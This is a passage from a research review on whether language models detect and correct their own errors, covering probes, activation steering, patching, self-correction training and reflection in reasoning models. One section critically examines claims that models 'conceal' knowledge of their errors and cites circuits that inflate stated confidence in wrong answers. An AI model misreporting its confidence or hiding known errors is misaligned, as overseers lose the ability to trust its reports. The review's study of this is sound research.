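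| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 | 0.738 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.801 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.772 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 | 0.692 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.771 |

When trained and tested on the same dataset, the probe beat the model's own verdict in five of six cases. If a teacher had time to check only 5% of Gemma's GSM8K solutions, choosing them with the probe would catch 48.7% of the errors, compared with 26.3% using the model's verdict.

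Some of the gap between the probe and Llama's verdict may come from clues in the text that Llama does not use, rather than from an internal error signal that does not affect its verdict. The probe learned from thousands of marked solutions, so it could also have learned which visible features tend to accompany errors. On MATH, the detector that used the seven visible features judged Llama's solutions better than Llama did (0.771 against 0.696), even though the researchers had trained it on the other collection.

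Moving a probe to the other collection lowered its AUROC in all six cases, by 0.040 to 0.270. In five of them, the transferred probe did worse than the model's verdict, which needed no training. The numerical precision of the weights and the limit on answer length also differed between the collections, so the change of problems may not be the only cause. Still, both collections contain mathematics problems, and a general error signal should carry over from one to the other. These probes seem to rely at least partly on clues specific to the data they learned from.

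Gulati and Wunder also point out that a probe trained on correctness may instead track the model's belief about correctness, since the two usually agree. This matters for defended errors because a probe that tracks belief would not flag the date 1867 as wrong if the model believed it.

### Whether models act on their confidence

A model could use an internal signal without describing it. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this with a method based on experiments in which animals can skip a trial when unsure. The model could either answer a question or delegate it to a teammate, whose record on earlier questions was in the prompt. The goal was to maximize the team's correct answers, so the model had reason to delegate questions it was likely to get wrong.

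Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, and could therefore check whether it delegated the ones it had missed. The analysis controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic, question length and, where available, human difficulty ratings. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the remaining correlation between earlier correctness and delegation was at most 0.3. The highest correlation was nearly 0.5 when the analysis replaced correctness with the uncertainty in a model's earlier token probabilities. The uncertainty measure is a fairer test of whether models use their uncertainty, because a model can be confident and wrong.

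Most of the models seemed to use an internal signal to some extent, and newer ones generally used it more. But visible signs of difficulty often influenced their decisions at least as much, sometimes in the wrong direction. Several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Some models rarely delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better member would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

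These decisions concern confidence before answering, so they do not show that a model can detect an error it has already made. Ackerman also does not connect them to any particular activations. He could not look inside most of these models, and suggests that studies of their activations should look for the signal behind the decisions.

### What a probe leaves open

Ghasemabadi and Niu describe Gnosis as a self-awareness mechanism, but the frozen model never receives the score Gnosis produces. A separate network does all the judging, and it learned from answers that someone else had marked. Kirin's probe on the logic task similarly helped an outside program. When the program kept only the 70% of answers that the probe rated highest, 92.6% were right, compared with 88.4% when it chose by visible features instead. The model wrote the same answers in both cases.

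A probe on the date 1867 could predict an error perfectly even if the model then confirmed the date. The probe's score would be the same whether the information never affected the verdict or affected it but was outweighed by a stronger tendency to say "yes". Distinguishing these cases requires experiments that change the activations.

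## Experiments that alter the internal error signal

To find out whether the information that a probe reads has any influence on a model's reply, researchers mostly change the activations in three ways:

- Steering adds a direction to the activations, such as the average difference between confident and unconfident answers.
- Patching copies activations from one run into another. If this brings back an ability that the researchers had disrupted, the copied activations carry enough information to support it.
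- Ablation replaces activations with an average over many questions, which removes whatever was specific to this one. If the ability survives, the model can do without them.

A probe can read the error signal at a position where none of these changes has any effect, so the model does not seem to use the signal there.

### Where stated confidence comes from

When a model rates its answer "highly likely" to be right, it may compute the rating on request or draw on a judgment it formed earlier. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests this mainly on Gemma 3 27B with short trivia answers. The prompt contains a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and a request for one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". At the line break, the model has processed the whole answer but not the request, because no position can draw on later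 text. If the activations there influence the rating, the model formed at least part of its judgment before the request.

The researchers computed a steering direction by subtracting the average activations for 25 answers with the lowest rating from the average for 25 with the highest. Adding this direction at the line break raised the model's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the colon just before the rating, the effect peaked at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break or at the colon before the answer, where the activations produce the answer's first token.

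They then copied the line-break activations from one question into another. Activations from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a confident answer, and activations from a confident answer raised a low rating. Swaps between two answers with similar ratings caused only some general disruption. If the line-break activations held only the content of the answer they came from, the effect should not have depended on the model's confidence in that answer.

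Blocking routes through the model gave similar results. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, stopping the final colon from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Stopping it from drawing directly on the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. With the longer prompt, blocking the line break made no difference, probably because the information had also spread to some of the roughly 100 tokens in between.

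Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in confidence ratings, and the line-break activations explained a further 38%, which fits the second-order model. However, steering raises or lowers confidence whether or not the answer is right. The experiments are good evidence that the model uses these activations when it states its confidence, but they do not make the confidence more accurate. Gemma's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

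### From a confidence rating to a verdict

A month later, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the same line break matters when Gemma decides if its answer is right. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged each answer (Y or N) and answered again. It endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The unrounded rates give a sensitivity (d') of 1.67 and a criterion (c) of −1.34, which is a strong bias towards "yes". With the same sensitivity but no bias towards either answer (c = 0), Gemma would endorse about 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones.

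Gemma's verdict on an answer strongly affected whether it changed that answer. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only 27% of those it had endorsed. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, whichever verdict it had given. Its overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Random sampling cannot explain this improvement, because the program always picked the most probable token. But the first prompt forbade reasoning and the second answers often included some, so part of the gain may come from that reasoning rather than from a signal that the first answer was wrong.

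The researchers trained probes on the line-break activations at layer 30 to predict what Gemma would do. The table compares the probes' AUROCs with those of the best predictions from the model's outputs, such as its stated confidence and token probabilities.

| What the researchers predicted | Number of answers | Model's outputs | Line-break probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y or N, all answers | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
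| Y or N, wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether Gemma changes a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

Stated confidence alone reached 0.80 in the first row and 0.52 in the last, barely better than guessing. The probe could predict the verdict very well before Gemma had processed the request to give one.

The probe was much weaker at predicting successful corrections. Kumaran and colleagues still take this result as a sign that the model represents whether it has the knowledge to correct an answer. The AUROC was higher, between 0.81 and 0.86, when Gemma replaced wrong answers written by GPT-4o. But Gemma had answered most of those questions correctly itself, so the probe may just have picked out the questions Gemma could answer. The AUROC was 0.86 on a task with only three possible labels, and 0.68 for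 a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on trivia.

#### Enough to drive the verdict, but not essential

To test whether Gemma uses the line-break activations for its verdict, the researchers replaced the answer tokens for 1,000 questions with averages. This removed the information about which answer Gemma was judging, and d' fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer at a time. In a separate test, they left the answer intact and ablated single positions.

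| Position | d' after restoring this position (normally 1.17) | d' after ablating this position (normally 1.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 1.23 at layer 15 | −0.21 at layer 22 |
| Line break after the answer | 0.89 at layer 30 | Within 0.07 of normal at every layer |
| Token after the line break | No recovery | Within 0.03 of normal at every layer |
| Last token of the prompt | 1.25 at layer 35 | 0 at layers 40 to 60 |

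Restoring the line break raised d' from 0.09 to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the sensitivity lost from the original 1.17. Ablating the line break alone did not reduce sensitivity, and the last token of the answer seems to carry much of the same information. At layer 27, ablating that token reduced d' to 0.82, and ablating the line break as well reduced it to 0.31. In Qwen 2.5 7B, restoring the line break similarly recovered about 70% of the lost sensitivity, and ablating it alone caused almost no loss.

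In the earlier study, ablating the line break did partly disrupt Gemma's confidence ratings. Perhaps the results differ because a small disturbance can move a rating to the neighbouring class but is less likely to flip a verdict. A verdict has only two options, and Gemma usually gave one of them a much higher probability.

The token after the line break carries a signal that is readable but unused. Probes could predict Gemma's verdict from the activations there, but restoring those activations did not improve performance, and ablating them did not reduce it. Probes alone could not have distinguished this token from the line break before it.

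The patching result leaves some doubt about whether the line break holds a judgment of the answer or enough of the answer itself for later layers to judge. The swaps in the confidence study are evidence against the second possibility for ratings, but Kumaran and colleagues do not report a similar swap for Y-or-N verdicts.

#### Errors that the signal also misses

The line-break probe learned to predict Gemma's verdict rather than whether the answer was right. Its scores correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict, 0.60 with stated confidence, and only 0.46 with correctness. For most of the errors that Gemma endorsed, the activations at the line break already favoured Y. If Gemma endorsed 1867, its internal judgment of the date would most likely be wrong too, rather than correct but blocked from affecting the verdict.

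Gemma's activations showed signs of doubt about some of the errors it endorsed. Among endorsed errors, the probe predicted which answers Gemma would later change with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.56 from the model's outputs. A single-letter answer doesn't show how close the decision was. Another direction in the same activations may also contain a better signal of correctness, like the one Gulati and Wunder's probes usually found on familiar kinds of problem.

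Patching brought Gemma's sensitivity back towards its normal level, but even at that level Gemma endorsed most of its errors. Neither study made the model better than normal at recognising its mistakes.

### A signal in mathematical reasoning

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". They had models solve problems from the MATH dataset step by step and then rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Qwen2.5 3B gave its wrong solutions an average rating of 4.55 and its right ones 4.87. A probe on the last token of each solution, trained on 100 problems and tested on 200 others, distinguished right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95. A probe applied after only the first step reached 0.79.

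In one example, the model had to calculate how much milk 52 cows give in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. It correctly calculated 260 litres a day but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe put the chance of an error at 93%. Anyone who reads the solution can see the mistake, so the probe's score is not evidence that the model has information missing from the text. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless present the example as a case in which the model knows it is wrong and does not say so.

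#### Weak points in the evidence for hidden awareness

To measure how much the text reveals, the researchers trained a simple classifier on word frequencies in the first step. Its AUROC was 0.59, compared with the probe's 0.79, and they treat the gap of 0.20 as concealed information. Word frequencies are a weak test, because they hardly show whether a calculation is right. The classifier also used only the first step, whereas the activations could reflect the question too, so the probe could have done better just by responding to the question's difficulty. The probe's score came from only 89 solutions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.84.

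The researchers did check for difficulty, by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Each of the four models in their table had only 13 to 24 problems with both kinds. For Qwen2.5 3B, the wrong solutions had higher error scores by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.55}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.65$$

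where $\Phi$ gives the share of the standard bell curve below a value. That is a real signal, but far weaker than 0.95 suggests. For a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations. For a reasoning model, it pointed the other way, though with just 14 problems this could be chance.

Some of the supposed errors may also have been unfinished solutions. The researchers report a limit of 512 tokens for the reasoning. Their largest model, with 72 billion parameters, solved only 33% of the problems, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion, solved 35%. The limit could explain this odd result if it cut off long solutions. A probe on the last token could then score well by detecting whether the solution had ended properly, much as in Kirin's example of errors caused by a token limit.

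"Conceal" is too strong a word for these results, because a probe cannot show that the information reached the process that produced the rating or that something suppressed it there. The model's ratings were also somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.67, because even a small difference in averages can help rank solutions when most ratings are near the top.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a similar gap, citing probes with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. It also cites a study that identified circuits (sets of connected components in a model) that inflate stated confidence in wrong answers. The circuit study comes closer to showing suppression because it identifies a cause of the stated confidence, whereas the probe results only show that the stated confidence lacks information present in the model.

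#### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the signal to improve answers. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Attempt | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the probe's error direction during reasoning | 53% before, 47–56% after | 60% before, 60–64% after |
| Pick the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 | 62% (random pick 56%, majority vote 75%) | 70% (random pick 72%, majority vote 75%) |
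| Ask the model to revise every solution | 60% before, 57% after | 70% before, 67% after |
| Blend in activations from a right solution, half and half | 65% before, 0% after | 33% before, 7% after |

The changes from steering are too small to interpret, since even with 200 problems, an accuracy of about 60% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The steering direction may also have been a poor choice, because a probe's weights can classify examples well without matching the direction the model uses. In the confidence study, Kumaran and colleagues steered with the difference between average activations instead.

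Using the probe to pick the best of 12 solutions changes no activations, so it tests only the probe. At least one of the 12 was right for 88% of the problems with the 3B model and 91% with the 7B model. A probe that could separate right from wrong solutions to the same problem with an AUROC near 0.95 should have picked a right one far more often. The actual probe's poor choices suggest it mainly separates hard problems from easy ones.

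In another version of the revision test, the researchers asked for a revision only when the solution was wrong, which raised accuracy by just one percentage point. However, they asked the model to review its solution and correct any errors it found, without telling it that there was one. The model still had to detect the error itself, so it was not given the information in the internal error signal.

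The patching test has a more basic flaw, because it copies activations between solutions of the same problem that use different words. A plus sign in one may line up with "therefore" in the other, so copying the full activations brings in information about the wrong words along with any error signal. When the activations were blended half and half, the smaller model's output became incoherent, which would probably happen whatever the error signal did. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this mismatch because their two runs had the same layout and differed only in the disrupted answer tokens.

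When Yuan and colleagues changed only the error direction on problems with both right and wrong solutions, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. These percentages match a sample of 15 problems in which the model got five right before the change and seven after. A difference of two problems does not prove that the method works, but it also does not support the claim that the signal has no causal role.

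### Reporting an error and reasoning correctly

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different outcomes. Both changed the model's activations, but Kumaran and colleagues checked whether it reported an error, while Yuan and colleagues checked whether it solved the problem. A signal can affect whether the model reports an error without supplying the missing knowledge or better method it needs to solve the problem.

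Yuan and colleagues do not report whether steering or patching changed the model's confidence ratings, so their results do not show whether the signal affects a model's reports about its work. The studies of Gemma instead left untested whether changing the line-break activations improves second answers. The probe's AUROC of 0.614 shows only that the activations weakly predict success.

Removing an error signal also seems unlikely to improve a model's reasoning. If the direction acts as a warning, adding it should make the model check its work more often, and subtracting it should make the model continue without checking. A fair test would have to include right steps as well as wrong ones, as with the word "Wait" in Tsui's experiments.

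### Computing a sum and checking it

A model can also compute the right answer without using it to check a written one. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied this in four small models, using sums of two single-digit numbers. A typical faulty solution stated that 5 + 8 = 16 and then that Jane has 13 apples, and the model had to say whether the reasoning was valid. It got credit only if it rejected the faulty solution and accepted a matching one without the error, so a model that rejected everything would score zero.

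| Model | Wrong sum, right final answer | Same wrong number in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

All four models always gave the right sum when completing the equation themselves, but they still tended to accept a solution that said 16 in both places. The researchers traced this to certain attention heads, components that let one position in the text draw on others. These heads, in the lower and middle layers, responded to whether the two numbers matched. When the researchers copied the heads' attention patterns from a prompt with mismatched numbers and strengthened them about threefold, all four models became much better at rejecting the repeated error.

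The models checked the numbers mainly in their middle layers, but the right sum became fully readable only in the upper layers. Each layer can use only what lower layers have computed, so the check came too early to use the sum.

To get around this, the researchers took the activations from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated sum and added them to layer 1 at the second digit. Every sum was between 10 and 19, so the first digit was always 1 and the error was always in the second. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, they report that accuracy on repeated errors improved by around 81%, apparently meaning percentage points. Its accuracy on solutions with only a wrong sum did not fall much. Two of the other models also improved a lot, but Llama improved less.

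Moving information that the models already had to an earlier layer helped them detect errors they normally missed. This is stronger evidence about defended errors than restoring an ability that the researchers had themselves disrupted. The models already represented the right sum but had not compared it with the wrong one, so there may have been no error signal to block. Writing out a new calculation could help for a similar reason, because the result becomes text that the lowest layers can use.

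The explanation may be incomplete even for these sums. Phi-3 Mini detected repeated errors best, and a probe could partly read the right sum in its middle layers, as the explanation implies. But a probe could also read the right sum to some extent in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 Math, which detected repeated errors worst. The study also covers only errors that the researchers inserted, very easy arithmetic and models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Larger models may check their sums differently.

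### Recovery from steering

Researchers can also use steering to create an error and see whether the model recovers. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while pushing their activations towards an unrelated topic at every token. In one run, Llama 3.3 70B started to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly relevant explanation. Another model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

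Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models recovered less than 1% of the time. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. The count misses cases where the model returned to the topic without saying so.

The researchers then looked for features involved in these recoveries, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. They found 26 features that responded differently when a question was paired with its own answer than when it was paired with an answer to another question. Setting these features to zero reduced the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce recoveries.

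About half of the restarts led to a better answer, both before and after the 26 features were removed. The features therefore seem to affect whether the model tries again more than whether it succeeds. But they don't cleanly detect errors, since roughly half were more active during off-topic text and the rest during on-topic text, and most recoveries still happened without them.

Telling the model to stop and get back on track whenever its answer went off topic had a similar effect in the other direction. Restarts rose to 31.7%, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed at about half.

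A control experiment suggests that off-topic words alone can trigger a restart, so the model does not need to detect the steering itself. Researchers began an unsteered Llama 3.3 70B's response with off-topic text and let the model continue. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. Continued steering made both restarts and successful corrections less likely. The steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases in the matching comparison, and about 50% of its corrections succeeded.

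Having on-topic text to continue from may not fully explain why the model stays on topic after a restart. With steering still on, continuations had an average relevance score of 8.7 when the model started from nothing, 30.4 when it continued from on-topic text written without steering, and 54.5 after its own correction. The wording of the correction may have guided the model better than ordinary on-topic text did, or correcting may have engaged other parts of the network. McKenzie and colleagues could not tell which.

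These recoveries are therefore weak evidence that a model can detect a hidden fault in its own processing. A plausible wrong date is harder to spot than a paragraph about body positions in an answer about probability, because the date looks much like a correct one.

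## Training on corrected answers and long reasoning

Before researchers trained models to correct themselves, many tried prompting them to do it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again, without telling them whether the first answer was right. Accuracy usually fell from the first answer to the last.

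| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | School mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure, but they had used the right answers to decide when a model should stop revising. The model therefore revised only its wrong answers and couldn't replace a right answer with a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

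Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. The wording of the request also affected accuracy. After one review, Llama 2's score on school mathematics fell 18.5 points when the researchers asked it to report any serious problems, and 4 points when they asked it to verify the answer and explain. Asking for problems seems to make a model more likely to change its answer, whether or not the answer is wrong.

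Two rates determine whether a second look helps. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta = (1-A)\,R - A\,H$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $R$ is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and $H$ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. With an $R$ of 35% and an $H$ of 19%, a model that starts at 17% accuracy gains about 26 points, while a model that starts at 90% loses about 14. A change in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of self-correction on its own. If training only makes a model more willing to revise, $R$ and $H$ should both rise. If it makes the model better at telling which answers are wrong, $R$ can rise without a rise in $H$.

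### Rewarding a second attempt

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write a right solution after a wrong one, using pairs of its own solutions to MATH problems. The model got better at fixing a stored set of its old mistakes but worse at fixing those it made after training. It also tended to repeat its first answer with few or no edits. After the researchers added examples in which both attempts were right, the model corrected none of its wrong answers on the 500 test problems.

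Reinforcement learning avoids the first problem, because the model practises on its current mistakes and earns a reward for right answers. But it can still learn to give the best first answer it can and then repeat it, which earns as much on the training problems as correcting does. Kumar and colleagues designed a method called SCoRe to prevent this, with two stages:

1. The model earns rewards only for its second attempt, and a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. The first attempts still contain mistakes, so the model can earn more only by improving on them.
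2. The model earns rewards for both attempts, plus a bonus for progress between them.

If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the total in the second stage is

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The researchers recommend an $\alpha$ above 1. With $\alpha = 2$, a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns 3 points, two right attempts earn 2, two wrong ones earn 0, and a right attempt followed by a wrong one costs 1.

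The next table gives the results on MATH. The last two columns are shares of all problems. Self-Refine is a way of prompting the original model without training it.

| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Imitating corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
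| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The original model's score fell 11.2 points on its second attempt, while the SCoRe model's rose 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. The SCoRe model gained 14.4 of those points by changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and 1.2, or six problems, by fixing more wrong answers. Much of the original model's loss seems to come from the instruction, which began by suggesting that "there might be an error in the solution above". Self-Refine cut the loss to 1 point without any training. On MATH, then, SCoRe mainly improved first answers and taught the model to keep right answers when a prompt suggested they might be wrong.

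The programming results are better evidence of correction. On the 164 HumanEval problems, SCoRe's second attempts fixed 25 wrong programs and broke five correct ones, while the original model's fixed 13 and broke eight. A model trained to imitate corrections repaired another model's faulty programs almost as well as SCoRe did (59.8% against 60.6%), but its second attempts at its own programs were worse than its first. Testing it only on another model's errors would have missed this failure.

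Even the programming results do not show that SCoRe improved error detection. The model rewrites its whole solution on the second attempt, so it may only have learned to solve problems more reliably on that attempt.

### Reflection after the first answer

Reasoning models have largely replaced this two-attempt procedure. In training, the model typically writes one long chain of thought and earns a reward if the final answer is right. The chains often contain phrases such as "Wait, let me double-check". *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this checking changes an answer.

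The researchers collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked each line that proposed an answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 marks. They called everything after the first proposed answer "reflection" and compared each proposed answer with the one before it.

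More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong. For most of the models, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure understates how well the models correct errors, because many reflections follow a right answer and have nothing to correct. A separate test of Qwen3-8B gives a better measure. The model's average accuracy was 80.9% when a program stopped it at its first proposed answer and 84.7% when it continued. Continuing therefore reduced the number of wrong answers by about a fifth. The program may have stopped some solutions too early, which would exaggerate the benefit.

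#### What training on reflection improves

Kang and colleagues then tested whether models learn to correct errors from examples of reflection. They made six training sets of 28 million tokens each by cutting long solutions off after the first proposed answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each set. Models trained on the solutions with the most reflection were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the solutions with the least. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later reflection accounted for 0.3.

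The researchers suggest that reflection exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem. However, they selected solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times, so most of the extra text presumably confirmed answers that were already right. That would explain why models learned little about correction from it.

To address this objection, the researchers ran a second experiment with about 6,000 problems. Each problem had one solution that contained a correction and one that only confirmed a right answer, and the researchers varied the share of each kind in the training data from 0% to 100%. After training, Llama followed a wrong answer with a right one 5.0% to 5.9% of the time, and Qwen did so 3.6% to 4.6% of the time. These rates did not rise with the share of corrections. The corrections came from Qwen3-8B, so this experiment had the same weakness as Kumar and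 colleagues' imitation training, which taught a model to fix mistakes it no longer made. Tsui's fine-tuning on corrections did reduce the blind spot, but mostly for errors that someone else had inserted.

Reinforcement learning similarly improved first answers more than later reflection. It raised first-answer accuracy by 4.6 points in one model and 7.7 in another, while the benefit of reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. The models may still have become somewhat better at correction, because training that removes easy errors from first answers leaves harder ones for reflection to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites Li's finding that weaker models correct a larger share of their errors than stronger models, whose errors are harder to correct.

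### Corrections before the first answer

Counting from the first proposed answer also misses every correction before it. Suppose a problem asks for 17 × 24 + 10. A model writes that 17 × 24 is 398, then "Wait, that should be 408", and answers 418. Kang and colleagues' method counts this as a right first answer with no correction. On harder problems the first proposed answer comes later, so more corrections like this one can come before it. Some of the improvement in first answers could therefore come from better correction.

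Some corrections may not appear in the text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in their activations and write only an answer. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model's leading option changed and stayed changed, and 52% of these reversals ended on the right answer. Accuracy was 34% higher on questions with a reversal, but the reversals may not have caused the difference.

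#### A direction that triggers backtracking

Studies of activations offer more direct evidence that reasoning training teaches models to backtrack, or abandon one line of reasoning and try another. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, with Llama 3.1 8B, the base model it came from. The researchers ran both models over the same reasoning text and recorded activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each point where the reasoning model had backtracked. For each model, they averaged these activations and subtracted the average over the rest of the text to get a steering direction.

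The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical. Adding either one made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but had no such effect on the base model. The base model therefore already represented something that often comes before backtracking, and fine-tuning seems to have linked it to the behaviour. The direction did not work by making the word "wait" itself more probable.

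This is evidence about willingness to revise. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting words and did not test whether the extra backtracking happened at errors or led to better answers. The direction was a poor probe for backtracking, since it was active throughout the text and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Random noise also made the model write "wait" somewhat more often. The study covers only one reasoning model, and Ward and colleagues think the direction is one of several triggers for backtracking.

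#### Learning when to use a reasoning step

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a reasoning model's advantage its base model could recover. They sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result, and found a direction in the base model's activations for each kind. The base model then solved problems with the reasoning model running alongside. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the program used the reasoning model's activations to select a kind of step and added the matching direction to the base model's activations.

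For four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, steering only 5% to 12% of tokens this way closed about 76% of the accuracy gap. On school mathematics, one 32-billion-parameter base model improved from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. Picking the kind of step at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap, and steering in random directions reduced accuracy.

The method closed only 11% of the gap for distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps its base model can already perform, while distillation adds new steps. They acknowledge that their method may also have failed to find suitable directions for the distilled models. The pair that Ward and colleagues studied showed almost no benefit. The two results are compatible, because fine-tuning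 can attach a new behaviour to an existing direction.

Knowing when to backtrack is close to knowing when something has gone wrong, so reinforcement learning could well improve error detection. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the timing came from the reasoning model, which could have been responding to difficulty or habit rather than to errors. Venhoff and colleagues also report only the combined effect of all the steps, so how much backtracking contributed is unknown.

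### Checking that does not respond to errors

*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models also reflect when their reasoning conflicts with their first guess, which often has little to do with mistakes. It measured first guesses by making the models answer each question 64 times without thinking. The guesses were usually wrong. On problems from the AIME, a hard math competition, DeepSeek-R1 got 3.3% right by guessing and 76.7% after reasoning. For the half of the questions where the guesses differed most from the final answer, the models' solutions were 21% to 43% longer.

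To test whether the guess caused the extra checking, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as one model had worked out an answer. The rest of its reasoning became 31% to 53% shorter, and accuracy hardly changed. Deleting the question also removes the text the model would check its answer against, so the guess may not explain the whole effect. But in a second experiment, training the model to have wrong first guesses led to more checking and training it to have right ones led to less, which supports the researchers' explanation.

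The guess resembles the second signal in Fleming and Daw's model because it can differ from the answer the language model worked out. But the guess is usually less accurate than that answer, so when they differ, the language model is mostly prompted to recheck right answers. A good signal for judging an answer has to be reliable as well as partly independent of that answer.

Much of this checking seems unnecessary. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) prevented five models from writing "wait" whenever the models gave the word a low probability. This made the models' solutions 8.4% to 18.7% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy.

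Models can also fail to correct an error after someone has pointed it out. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight leading models of the time to write new trick questions for a psychological test without copying existing ones. The researchers told each model which of its questions had failed, asked it to explain why, and had it try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But 85.4% of the failed retries failed in the same way as before, often by copying again.

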